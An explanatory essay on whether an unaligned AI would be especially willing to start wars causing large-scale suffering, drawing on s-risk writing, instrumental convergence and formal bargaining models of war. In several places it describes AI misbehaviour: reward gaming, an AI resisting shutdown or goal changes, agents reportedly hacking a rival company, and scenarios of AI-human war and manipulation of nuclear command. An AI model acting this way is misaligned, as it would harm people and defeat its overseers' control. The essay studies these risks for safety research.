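# Unaligned AI and its willingness to start conflicts that cause large-scale suffering

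## The claim and the terms it rests on

Some researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that an unaligned AI would be especially willing to start conflicts in which very many beings suffer. An AI is unaligned, or misaligned, if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Alignment research aims to prevent that, most often by building systems that are intent-aligned, meaning that they try to do what their human overseers want. If these researchers are right, alignment research not only helps keep humans in control but also lowers the chance of wars that could be worse than any in history.

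The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing large-scale suffering, published a short version of the argument in Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023). DiGiovanni writes that an unaligned system "might also be especially willing to initiate conflicts" that lead to large-scale suffering. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering that is large compared with all the suffering one should expect in the future.

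The sentence comes from a passage on alignment research as one way to reduce s-risks. DiGiovanni first says that an AI outside human control would probably use the resources within its reach for its own goals, and might run great numbers of suffering computations in the process. Conflict is the second reason, given in that one sentence. DiGiovanni then adds that solving alignment would leave human decision-makers better placed to think about how to settle space without spreading suffering.

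In the same guide, however, DiGiovanni writes that alignment as a whole appears neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. An AI that faithfully serves people might serve cruel people, or people who care little about digital minds. And coarse control over an AI's preferences might be enough to rule out the worst outcomes even if full alignment fails. The guide also lists ways alignment work could backfire.

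DiGiovanni's sentence about conflict refers back to an earlier discussion of how an AI might come to create suffering on purpose. Training might select for a preference to harm others. An almost successful attempt at alignment might leave an AI that attends to suffering but increases it, which DiGiovanni calls a near miss. Or AIs with different goals might fail to compromise and, as a tactic, harm what the others value. The word "especially" implies a comparison between unaligned and aligned AIs, but the discussion doesn't make one, and the near miss is a danger of alignment work that nearly succeeds. The claim is a hedged conjecture, and most of its support has to come from elsewhere.

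### How an AI comes to pursue the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals into code. During training, the system acts or produces text, a scoring rule rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and sometimes a system can raise it without doing what they want, which researchers call goal misspecification. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a case closer to today's chatbots, in which feedback on answers made AI systems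 better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct but no better at answering correctly.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its score is well chosen, a problem usually called goal misgeneralisation. In another experiment from the same review, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward had been right throughout, but while the coin stayed in one place, seeking the coin and going to that spot earned the same reward.

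None of these agents would start a war, and Thorstad doubts that such failures grow into ones that matter. Misalignment comes in degrees, and an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The dangerous case is an AI that gives far too little weight to what it does to others. Thorstad finds the examples of this weak because many come from very simple systems. Language models understand a good deal about what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human a tumour to cure cancer faster, it refused for the right reasons.

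A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about conduct, though. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into a rival company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. Those agents were far more sophisticated than the one with the bucket. But the break-in was a means to an end, so it is no evidence that the agents had an alien final goal, and hacking a company is very different from being willing to wage war.

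### Indifference and what follows from it

The academic argument that AI could be dangerous starts from a machine that is indifferent to people, whereas popular accounts often feature one that hates them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He argued that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, and called this the orthogonality thesis, after the right angle between independent axes on a graph. A very intelligent system might care only about calculating the decimals of pi or counting the grains of sand on a beach.

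The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build, as Bostrom notes. The view that most unaligned AIs would be indifferent to suffering therefore needs a further argument. DiGiovanni argues that the space of possible goals is large and suffering plays no part in most of them, so most alignment failures should produce a goal to which suffering is irrelevant. This would be a strong argument if goals were drawn at random in training, but they are not. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of grudges and revenge, and DiGiovanni grants that a model may pick up vengeful tendencies from it. Indifference is only a reasonable first guess about an unaligned AI.

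*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to orthogonality itself, arguing that it is unrealistic to separate intelligence from values because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs. On this view, what a creature learns depends on what it must do to survive and flourish. That may well be true of animals. But an AI whose intelligence was tied to its values in the same way would not necessarily have the values its developers intended, and the comparison with creatures shaped by the need to survive gives little reason to expect it to be peaceful.

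An indifferent AI would neither seek out suffering nor sacrifice any progress toward its goal to avoid it. It could still come into conflict with humans, even if its goal has nothing to do with them, because they are in the way of means it finds useful. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, the AI that calculates pi can produce more decimals with more computers, which require matter and energy that humans are using. It also has a reason to stay in operation, even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it can't produce decimals if humans switch it off. It would resist a change to its goal for the same reason.

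Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning predicts behaviour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Christian Tarsney, 2025) puts it in mathematical form. The paper models an agent's final goal as a function that assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each of a finite set of at least three possible outcomes. It represents ignorance about the goal by drawing this function at random, favouring no outcome over another and excluding no function. Roughly, an aim is convergent if an agent with such a random goal is more likely than not to do best by pursuing it. Tarsney shows that power passes this test in several versions, but also proves that no convergent aim ranks all the options an agent might face. In many situations neither option gives more power than the other in the relevant sense, so one cannot predict the choice without knowing the goal. Predictions improve when absolute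 or nearly absolute power is within the agent's reach.

Thorstad argues that an AI would not necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because people also care about fairness and the welfare of others. Anyone predicting catastrophe must show that an AI would pursue power despite almost any harm to everyone else, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful. An AI wholly indifferent to others would lack the concerns that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank, so the objection is strongest against the assumption that training will produce such extreme indifference.

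A more awkward problem for the claim about conflict is that instrumental convergence explains why an unaligned AI would have interests that compete with others', but not why it would fight over them. Bostrom's clearest case is an AI that can take what it likes because it has no serious rival, and Tarsney's result is likewise most predictive near absolute power. But a conflict needs an opponent, and Bostrom warns that when other agents have similar power, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that researchers do not fully understand. A rival strong enough to fight back can make seizing resources not worth the losses, and an AI with a reason to survive has a reason to avoid a war it might lose.

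### Which suffering counts

Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An s-risk is incidental if the suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to reach some other goal. For instance, an AI might run enormous numbers of simulated minds to predict how people behave. An s-risk is agential if someone causes harm on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. An s-risk is natural if no powerful agent is involved, as would be the case if animals on a great many planets suffered from hunger and predation as wild animals do on Earth.

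Baumann places war among the agential s-risks. Combatants suffer, extreme conflict feeds cruelty, and one side may threaten the worst outcome it can bring about to make the other yield. The category only partly fits an indifferent AI. It might deliberately carry out a threat as a tactic, but it might also cause suffering incidentally, because its war effort used minds that suffer.

Baumann uses "s-risk" only for risks of suffering several orders of magnitude greater than what exists now. He therefore excludes factory farming, even though people killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, by DiGiovanni's figures. By that standard, a war confined to Earth could kill every human being and still not qualify. A conflict would probably have to involve settlements in space or vast populations of digital minds, and philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer. DiGiovanni's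 sentence on conflict uses the looser phrase "large-scale suffering", which could include a terrible war on Earth. Baumann also cautions that all such scenarios are informed guesses, and that together they may account for only a small fraction of s-risks because there may be many that nobody has thought of yet.

### Five steps and three pairs of opponents

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took a related worry, that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, and split it into six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true. Readers could then see which premise they doubted. DiGiovanni's sentence can be split in the same way:

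1. The AI has the power to fight, and it faces a rival able to resist.
2. The two sides fail to reach a settlement, or the AI prefers fighting to settling.
3. It is the AI that starts the conflict.
4. The conflict causes suffering on a very large scale, and not only death.
5. All this is likelier with an unaligned AI than with an aligned one.

Carlsmith's criteria are a useful guide to the power such an AI would need. It would have to outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as military strategy or scientific research. It would also make and carry out plans, and its model of the world would represent with reasonable accuracy what it could gain from power over people.

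Failure to settle needs an explanation because war destroys things that both sides could have divided. Two rational opponents may still fight if each misjudges the other's strength or cannot trust the other to keep a deal. An AI might also be spiteful and want to frustrate its rival as an end in itself. Who starts the war is a separate question from why the two sides fail to settle. Humans who feared an unaligned AI might strike first, in which case the AI would be a cause of the war without having started it. An AI that killed everyone quickly would bring about one of the worst events imaginable, but not the large-scale suffering that DiGiovanni describes.

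The comparison with an aligned AI works differently from the rest of the claim. Let U be the probability that the first four steps all come true if a powerful AI is unaligned, and A the same probability if it is aligned. An even chance at each step, given the ones before, would put U at about 6 per cent, but the reason to work on alignment depends on the gap, U − A, rather than on U alone. A could be high if the people an aligned AI obeys are at war or make threats recklessly. Willingness also differs from probability, because an unaligned AI could be quite willing to fight and never get the chance, while an obedient one controlled by an aggressive government would get many chances.

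The steps also differ depending on who is fighting. The adversarial relationship Carlsmith describes is between AI systems and the humans who want to stop them. DiGiovanni's account of failed compromise concerns AIs with different goals, which could both command resources on a scale that humanity does not. In a third case, an AI sets humans against each other and stays out of the fighting. The AI need not suffer the war's losses, so it has less reason than a combatant to prefer a settlement. The best-known example is an AI that gets countries to fire nuclear missiles at one another. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that safeguards in command-and-control systems rule this out "at present", according to the Los Angeles Times in *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). They added that this could change if AI models become part of the decision-making chain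 or break into those systems.

Nobody has observed an unaligned AI powerful enough for any of these cases, so all the evidence is indirect: formal models of war, models of what training selects for, analysis of how conflict produces suffering, experiments with language models, and reports about deployed agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds growing evidence that AI systems can undermine human control in limited ways, but judges present capabilities insufficient for an actual loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which grades the quality of the evidence rather than the probability. The evidence was weak mainly because the test settings were artificial. The systems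 tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

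## Formal models of why rational agents fight

An unaligned AI and a strong rival would both lose from a war that destroyed what they could have divided. Political scientists face the same puzzle in explaining wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops the two sides from agreeing on the result without fighting, and much of the later formal work on war starts from that question.

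Fearon distinguished three kinds of explanation for war. Leaders may be irrational. They may benefit from wars while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Or they may be rational, take all the losses into account, and fight anyway. Fearon's paper deals only with the third kind, which is the hardest to explain. It is a natural starting point for AI because researchers usually model a very capable AI as an agent that picks whatever action has the best expected result by its own standards. The second kind is also relevant, since an AI indifferent to suffering is much like a leader who doesn't suffer the losses of war.

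### The bargaining range

In Fearon's simplest illustration, two parties divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep it. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each party, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each party more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting.

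Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats the cost as a share of the prize. A and B dispute a good worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes what is left after the fighting has destroyed a share d. On average, war brings A p(1 − d) and B (1 − p)(1 − d). Now suppose a settlement gives A the share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers it to war if

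x > p(1 − d),

and B prefers it to war if 1 − x > (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the same as

x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The divisions between these two limits form the bargaining range. Its width is d, the share that war would destroy. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A would win nine times out of ten, the range moves to between 0.72 and 0.92 but stays just as wide. B then gets little, but more than it could expect from fighting.

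A and B have no reason to fight in this model, even though each wants everything and whatever one gains the other loses. Competing goals, which instrumental convergence would give an unaligned AI and its rivals, are therefore not enough to produce a war.

The result requires three assumptions. There must be one true probability that A would win, even if the two sides' estimates differ. The disputed good must be divisible, or the sides must be able to compensate each other with side payments. And neither side can prefer an even chance of all or nothing to getting half the prize for certain. Fearon doubts that many state leaders have violated this last condition, though Hitler may have.

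### An AI that does not mind the suffering

The claim that an unaligned AI would be "especially willing" to fight requires a model in which war sometimes happens. Fearon provides one, in which one side makes a demand without knowing how much the other side minds war. The model is easier to follow if the loss from war is a separate quantity c, so that war is worth p − c to the side making the demand. In the example with p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side loses 0.1 on average through the destruction, so c = 0.1. But c can include more than material losses, because it covers everything the decision-maker minds about the war and nothing else.

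Suppose an AI demands the share x from a rival and makes no second offer. The rival can accept 1 − x or fight. Both know p, but the AI does not know the rival's cost of war, k, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C.

The rival fights if war is worth more to it than the share it has been left, that is, if 1 − p − k > 1 − x. This holds when k < x − p. Let m stand for x − p, the amount by which the demand exceeds the AI's chance of winning. The probability of war is then m/C, and the AI's expected payoff is

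(1 − m/C)(p + m) + (m/C)(p − c) = p + m − m(m + c)/C.

A larger m brings the AI more if the rival gives in, but makes it likelier that the rival won't. The payoff stops rising where 1 − (2m + c)/C = 0, which gives m = (C − c)/2. At this best demand the probability of war is

m/C = (1 − c/C)/2.

If c is at least C, the AI demands no more than p and there is no war. Fearon proves a general version for many distributions of the rival's cost, and the uniform distribution between 0 and C gives the simplest formula.

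In an example with C = 0.4 and p = 0.5, an AI that ignores suffering counts only its material losses, so c = 0.1. It demands 0.65 and ends up at war 37.5 per cent of the time. A second AI has the same material losses but also minds the suffering a war would cause, which adds 0.2, so c = 0.3. It demands 0.55 and ends up at war 12.5 per cent of the time. The first AI would much rather have the rival give in than fight. It still risks war because it gets about 0.556 on average by demanding 0.65, even with the wars included, and would get only 0.5 by making a demand the rival is certain to accept.

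This example is the best formal support for DiGiovanni's sentence. The AI's indifference to one kind of loss from war is enough to triple the risk, even without hatred or a taste for cruelty. The example also shows that the word "initiate" is ambiguous, because the AI makes the demand but the rival decides to fight.

But alignment and c are less closely linked than the example implies. Fearon points out that c measures the cost of war relative to what a side could gain from it, so two states with little to win from each other have a high c even if a war would do little damage. An AI that places an enormous value on the prize has a low c even if it cares about suffering. An aligned AI could have a low c for this reason if its overseers believed that humanity's whole future was at stake. And an AI that faithfully serves people who don't care who gets hurt has the same c as the indifferent one.

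The numbers also depend on the rule that the AI makes a single offer and the rival must accept it or fight. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008), in *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, analysed a model in which the parties can reach agreement after some delay. If both sides can tolerate waiting, uncertainty about the rival may delay agreement rather than cause a war.

An AI that minds war also gets less when the rival makes the offer. A rival that knows p and c will offer p − c, which is just enough to make fighting pointless. Neither AI fights, but the indifferent AI gets 0.4 and the AI that minds suffering gets 0.2. If the rival has to guess the AI's cost, the indifferent AI is again the one that fights. Suppose the rival's own cost is 0.1 and it thinks the AI's could be anything from 0 to 0.4. By the same calculation as before, it keeps 0.65 and offers 0.35. The indifferent AI (c = 0.1) can expect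 0.4 from war and refuses, while the AI that minds suffering (c = 0.3) can expect only 0.2 and accepts.

Developers or governments who foresaw such bargaining would have a motive to build an AI that disregards suffering, or at least appears to. Such an AI would not be unaligned, since its makers would have intended this trait.

### Why the two sides cannot simply ask

In the demand example, war results from something the AI does not know. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) includes this among several ways rational agents can end up in a costly conflict, one that leaves every party worse off than some available settlement. The essay is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs with roughly the full range of human abilities. According to Clifton, apart from a few cases too implausible to matter, such a conflict requires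 private information, an inability to make binding promises, or a failure to coordinate. The first two come from Fearon.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other side does not. It can prevent the two sides from seeing that a bargain acceptable to both exists. If both parties in the $100 example are sure that they would win, each values war at $80 and will not settle for less, so no split satisfies both. But rational agents should realise that they can't both be right, and they could share what they know. A lack of information therefore does not explain war unless we also know why they don't share it.

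Fearon argues that each side also wants good terms, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight. Suppose the AI in the example asked its rival how much it minded war, and demanded less if the rival said it was ready to fight. Every rival would then say so, whether or not it was true, and the AI would learn nothing. Fearon proves that if the messages themselves don't affect either side's payoffs and the AI does not choose among demands at random, it makes the same demand as it would without communication, and the risk of war does not change.

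The crisis before the First World War went much like this. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it made little impression in Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A side can make its claims of resolve more believable by doing something that requires a real sacrifice, such as mobilising troops. The signal works only if a less determined side would not dare to send it. Actions that carry a real risk of war meet this condition very well, so an attempt to prove resolve can cause the war it was meant to prevent.

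Sometimes a side has reason to hide its strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even, provided that Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and a good plan. They might have won concessions by explaining how they planned to win, but this would have helped the Russians stop them. An AI could face the same problem if, for example, it found a flaw in a rival's computer systems, because proving that the flaw existed would give the rival a chance to repair it.

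Powell doubts that private information explains the longest wars. Powell's undated chapter *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* cites Fearon's finding that a quarter of civil wars last at least ten years and a tenth last more than twenty-five. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows the other's tactics and determination well, so a war that continues must have another cause. This matters for the argument about suffering because longer wars allow more time for it.

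The standard private-information models also imply that a side with full knowledge of its opponent will always appease it, however large the concessions required. In the example with d = 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so B can offer A 0.4 and keep 0.6. B keeps everything that war would have destroyed, so appeasement always leaves it better off than fighting. Powell finds this a strange account of 1939, when Britain's growing certainty about what Hitler wanted made it more willing to fight.

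### Promises that neither side can rely on

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on an agreement to leave each other alone, and they can't build trust through repeated dealings because whoever is cheated dies.

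A large advantage from attacking first can also lead states or AIs to war. Suppose A has a 0.65 probability of winning if it attacks first and 0.35 if it is attacked, and a settlement would divide what is in dispute. To keep A from attacking, the settlement must give A a share of at least 0.65 minus A's cost of war. To keep B from attacking, A's share must be at most 0.35 plus B's cost of war. If both costs are 0.1, A's share must be at least 0.55 and at most 0.45, so no settlement can keep the peace. If A minds suffering and its cost is therefore 0.3, while B's is still 0.1, any share from 0.35 to 0.45 will keep the peace. Indifference to suffering makes war more likely through this mechanism too, even without uncertainty.

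Fearon does not think that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to make one side attack regardless of any agreement. Even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in the value of attacking first did not reason that way. Such advantages more plausibly narrow the range of workable settlements, which makes it easier for other causes to lead to war.

A commitment problem can also arise when one side is gaining strength, as an AI with quickly growing abilities would be. The rising side can promise to keep its demands moderate, but both sides know that it will be able to insist on better terms once it is stronger. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. German leaders had this fear about Russia before 1914. Powell shows more generally that fighting breaks out if power shifts,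 from one period to the next, by more than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting.

Sometimes the disputed object is a source of power, so conceding it weakens a side in every later negotiation. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid. Computing hardware could play the same role in disputes between AIs, since the side that received it would be more capable in the next dispute.

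Fearon treated indivisible objects, such as a throne, as a separate but rather unlikely cause of war. Powell argues that disputes over them are also commitment problems. A war over an indivisible object is in effect a destructive lottery, and both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds. According to Fearon, Sicilian Mafia families apparently kept the peace by drawing lots for construction contracts. States, however, lack a way to make the loser of the draw accept the result.

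### Incompatible commitments

The ability to make binding commitments creates a danger of its own, which Fearon left out by assuming that rational agents will find a peaceful solution if a stable one exists. Clifton drops this assumption. A rational agent does what is best given its beliefs about what others will do, and those beliefs can be wrong.

The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. In one version, two AIs divide a resource. Each can either bind itself to demand 60 per cent and fight if it gets less, or stay flexible. If only one binds itself, the other gives in and takes 40. If neither does, they split the resource evenly. If both do, they fight a destructive war that leaves each with 20.

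| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
| **A binds itself to 60** | A 60, B 40 | A 20, B 20 |

Let q be the probability that A assigns to B binding itself. A gets 60 − 40q on average if it binds itself and 50 − 10q if it stays flexible, so binding is better whenever q is below one third. If each AI thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other will bind itself, it is rational for both to do so, and they go to war even though neither has misjudged the other's strength or broken a promise.

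As in the earlier examples, an AI that minds war more is more careful. If it valued war at 0 instead of 20, it would commit only if q were below one fifth. But a rival that knew this would have more reason to expect the AI to stay flexible, and so more reason to commit first.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why AIs might commit with little knowledge of each other. In Chicken, the first driver to visibly throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must then swerve to avoid a crash. If both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash. Because committing first is an advantage, agents who choose purely by consequences are under pressure to commit early, before they have learned much about their rivals or thought hard about the risks.

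In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide early on to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side a gain in proportion to the most it could have hoped for. Both are textbook standards of fairness, but they do not always give the same division. When the AIs meet years later, each considers the other's demand bullying, and their earlier decisions lock them into all-out war.

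Unlike the demand example, this one gives no reason to worry about unaligned AIs in particular. An AI with good values and a firm sense of fairness could make this mistake too, and Kokotajlo worries that a value-aligned AI would get into fights with agents that have other values. Kokotajlo says the stakes justify much more thought, but does not say that disaster is the default outcome.

Powell sees little value in explaining war as a coordination failure unless one can also explain why the parties end up with a bad outcome when a better one was available. That is a fair criticism of a theory meant to explain actual wars, but it applies less to a warning about AI agents that could make more binding commitments than any government can and would have no history of dealing with one another.

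### Whether advanced AIs could avoid these traps

States fight partly because they cannot rewrite their own motives or let rivals inspect their thinking. AIs might be able to do both. An AI could let a rival examine a copy of itself until the rival was satisfied about its strength and intentions. Two AIs could also build a joint successor designed to carry out their treaty and hand their resources over to it. Clifton describes both possibilities as grounds for optimism.

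In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook commitment problem, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Inspection can solve this problem if each player sends a computer program that can read the other's code. Suppose both send the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by sending a different one, because the other player's program would then cheat.

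The ability to prove their strength may also be enough to make agents disclose private information about it. The strongest agents benefit from disclosing their strength because weaker rivals will then give way. Once they have done so, everyone knows that an agent that stays silent is not among the strongest. The next strongest then gain nothing by silence, so they disclose their strength too. This repeats until only the weakest are silent, and others can infer that they are weak.

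This process breaks down if an agent cannot reveal its strength without revealing something else. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example in which one country decides what to offer another, whose army may be weak or strong. The second country also has a weak point, which inspectors sent to assess its army would discover. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, receives an offer fit for a weak one, and goes to war. If a strong army would win 70 per cent of the time, a weak one would win 30 per cent, and war costs each side 0.1, the paper's formula implies that the first country makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance of facing a strong army is below two thirds.

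As a remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which the second country opens itself to inspection only if the first has bound itself to make a fair offer and not to exploit the weak point. They prove that agents able to make such arrangements always have available an efficient outcome that no agent would gain by departing from alone (an equilibrium). The proof does not guarantee that the agents would reach that outcome, and DiGiovanni and Clifton note that current systems lack the necessary abilities.

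Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might fight anyway. One is competitive pressure. If designing a more transparent successor takes time and effort, an AI that stops to do so may fall dangerously behind its rivals, especially in an early period when several AIs are gaining power at once.

AIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they can inspect a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. During that time, they might be little better than humans at avoiding war.

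Fundamental limits to computation may also prevent an AI from learning how willing a rival is to fight. If the rival is a vast and complex civilisation of AIs, its willingness may depend on so many things that the only way to find out would be to run enormous simulations of it. Even then, the AI running them might be unable to verify that the civilisation it had been shown was the real one. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a more mundane version of this problem. Schemes for conditional commitment require agents to reveal their strategies or the source code of their models, which may be impractical.

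A partial improvement in the ability to commit might even do harm. Clifton notes that an agent whose threats have become somewhat more credible may make more threats, and so carry out more, before either side can commit well enough to rule out war.

### Why openness does not cure incompatible commitments

These three reasons, except perhaps computational limits, would weaken as AIs became more capable. Incompatible commitments could remain a problem even if AIs could read each other perfectly and make any binding commitment, because each agent would still have to choose its commitments before knowing what the others had chosen.

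*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) demonstrates this with the example of arranging a meeting. Two people leave it to their AI assistants to agree on one of three times. Each person has a different favourite, worth 3 to that person and 1 to the other. The third time is worth 1 to both, and if they don't meet, both get 0. The assistants are programs that read each other's code before they choose.

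Suppose two people each send a program to agree on a meeting time, and each program can read the other in full. It might seem sensible to send a program that insists on its owner's favourite time but gives in if the other program never will. Anyone who expects to face this program does best to send one that never gives in. If both people reason this way, both send programs that never give in, and there is no meeting. Letting the programs read each other doesn't prevent this, because a program that insists unconditionally doesn't use what it reads. The failure happens because each person was wrong about which program the other would send.

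Agents might avoid some conflicts by making commitments they can withdraw if those commitments clash. *Boomerang*, a proposal for dissolving some commitment races, would impose a waiting period before any commitment became binding. At the end of that period, each party could confirm or withdraw its commitment after seeing what the others had decided. But an agent known to back down invites others to demand more. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) makes this point with an example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent before they can check what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the demands clashed, but might refuse to because the other would then exploit the promise.

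DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a different fix, which keeps the demands as they are and changes only what happens when they conflict. Each program contains a renegotiation clause. If the demands conflict and both clauses name the same fallback, both programs switch to it. In the meeting example, the fallback could be the third time, which gives each person 1 instead of nothing. Because the clause operates only when there would otherwise be a conflict, its owner loses no bargaining power. They prove that each player will want some clause of this kind, provided that nobody punishes another player simply for being willing to renegotiate. They also assume that the programs can read each other's code exactly.

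According to the research agenda, advanced AIs are likely, but not overwhelmingly so, to adopt such arrangements by default, because the AIs or the humans directing them might make an earlier commitment that rules them out. The agenda also describes a side effect, which is that agents who expect less harm if bargaining fails may demand more, and others may refuse to take part for that reason.

The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) takes a more confident view. It argues that participants in a commitment race have better options than the drivers in Chicken, who can only go straight or swerve. The renegotiation clause is a good example of such an option, so the post may well be right about AIs that have time to think. But Kokotajlo worries about what AIs do before they become wise, and a commitment made then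 could bind the wiser AI that comes later.

### Possibility, direction and frequency

Rational agents would fight if the assumptions behind any of these mechanisms held, but that doesn't establish how often the assumptions would hold. Fearon concedes that private information and the absence of a world government are constant features of international politics, so they can't by themselves explain why only some disputes end in war. Powell writes that models of shifting power are too general to calibrate, and that the shifts they require look suspiciously large.

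The demand example has the same weakness, because its figures of 37.5 and 12.5 per cent depend on an arbitrary choice of 0.4 for C, the highest cost that the rival might attach to war. With C = 0.2, the indifferent AI goes to war 25 per cent of the time and the AI that minds suffering never does. With C = 1, the figures are 45 and 35 per cent. The indifferent AI is more likely to go to war in all three cases, but the difference is 25 percentage points when C is 0.2 or 0.4 and only 10 when C is 1, and nobody knows which value would be realistic.

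Even the direction of this effect holds only for a given dispute. The model assumes that the AI and its rival already have something to bargain over, and it does not predict how many such disputes there will be. An AI known to give way might face far more demands than one that everybody fears. Fearon mentions small nations that fought hopeless wars against much larger ones to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. If an AI that wants to avoid suffering had to earn such a reputation, it would first have to fight some wars that an indifferent AI would not.

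## Formal models applied to a war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies models that Fearon and Powell built to explain wars between states to humans and AGIs. He concludes that there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally. Goldstein calls the paper the first careful analysis of the possibility, but Totschnig had already argued in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that an AGI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them.

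The AIs in Goldstein's model have three features. Their goals conflict with human goals, partly because of instrumental convergence. They reason strategically, predicting what others will do and planning around it. And they have roughly human-level power. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with humans.

Goldstein thinks AIs could fight a war without having a government. The opponent might be a single AI, many copies of one AI, or a group of different AIs that had learned to pool resources and make joint decisions. The war might also be a civil war, fought by AIs living under human governments that give them few rights. One reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither humans nor AIs would form a unified party. Goldstein replied that one AI, or several acting together, would only need to become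 strong enough to compete with human states. This does not resolve the objection about humans, because governments may disagree about how to treat AIs, and a bargain with one does not bind the others.

### Disagreement about who would win

Two sides may fail to settle because each expects to win. If war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, some division satisfies both sides as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125 per cent. They can therefore settle if each puts its own chance at 60 per cent, but not if each puts it at 65 per cent.

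Goldstein expects wide disagreement because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and the fighting might be over computer networks rather than territory. Researchers have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals, and AIs often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations.

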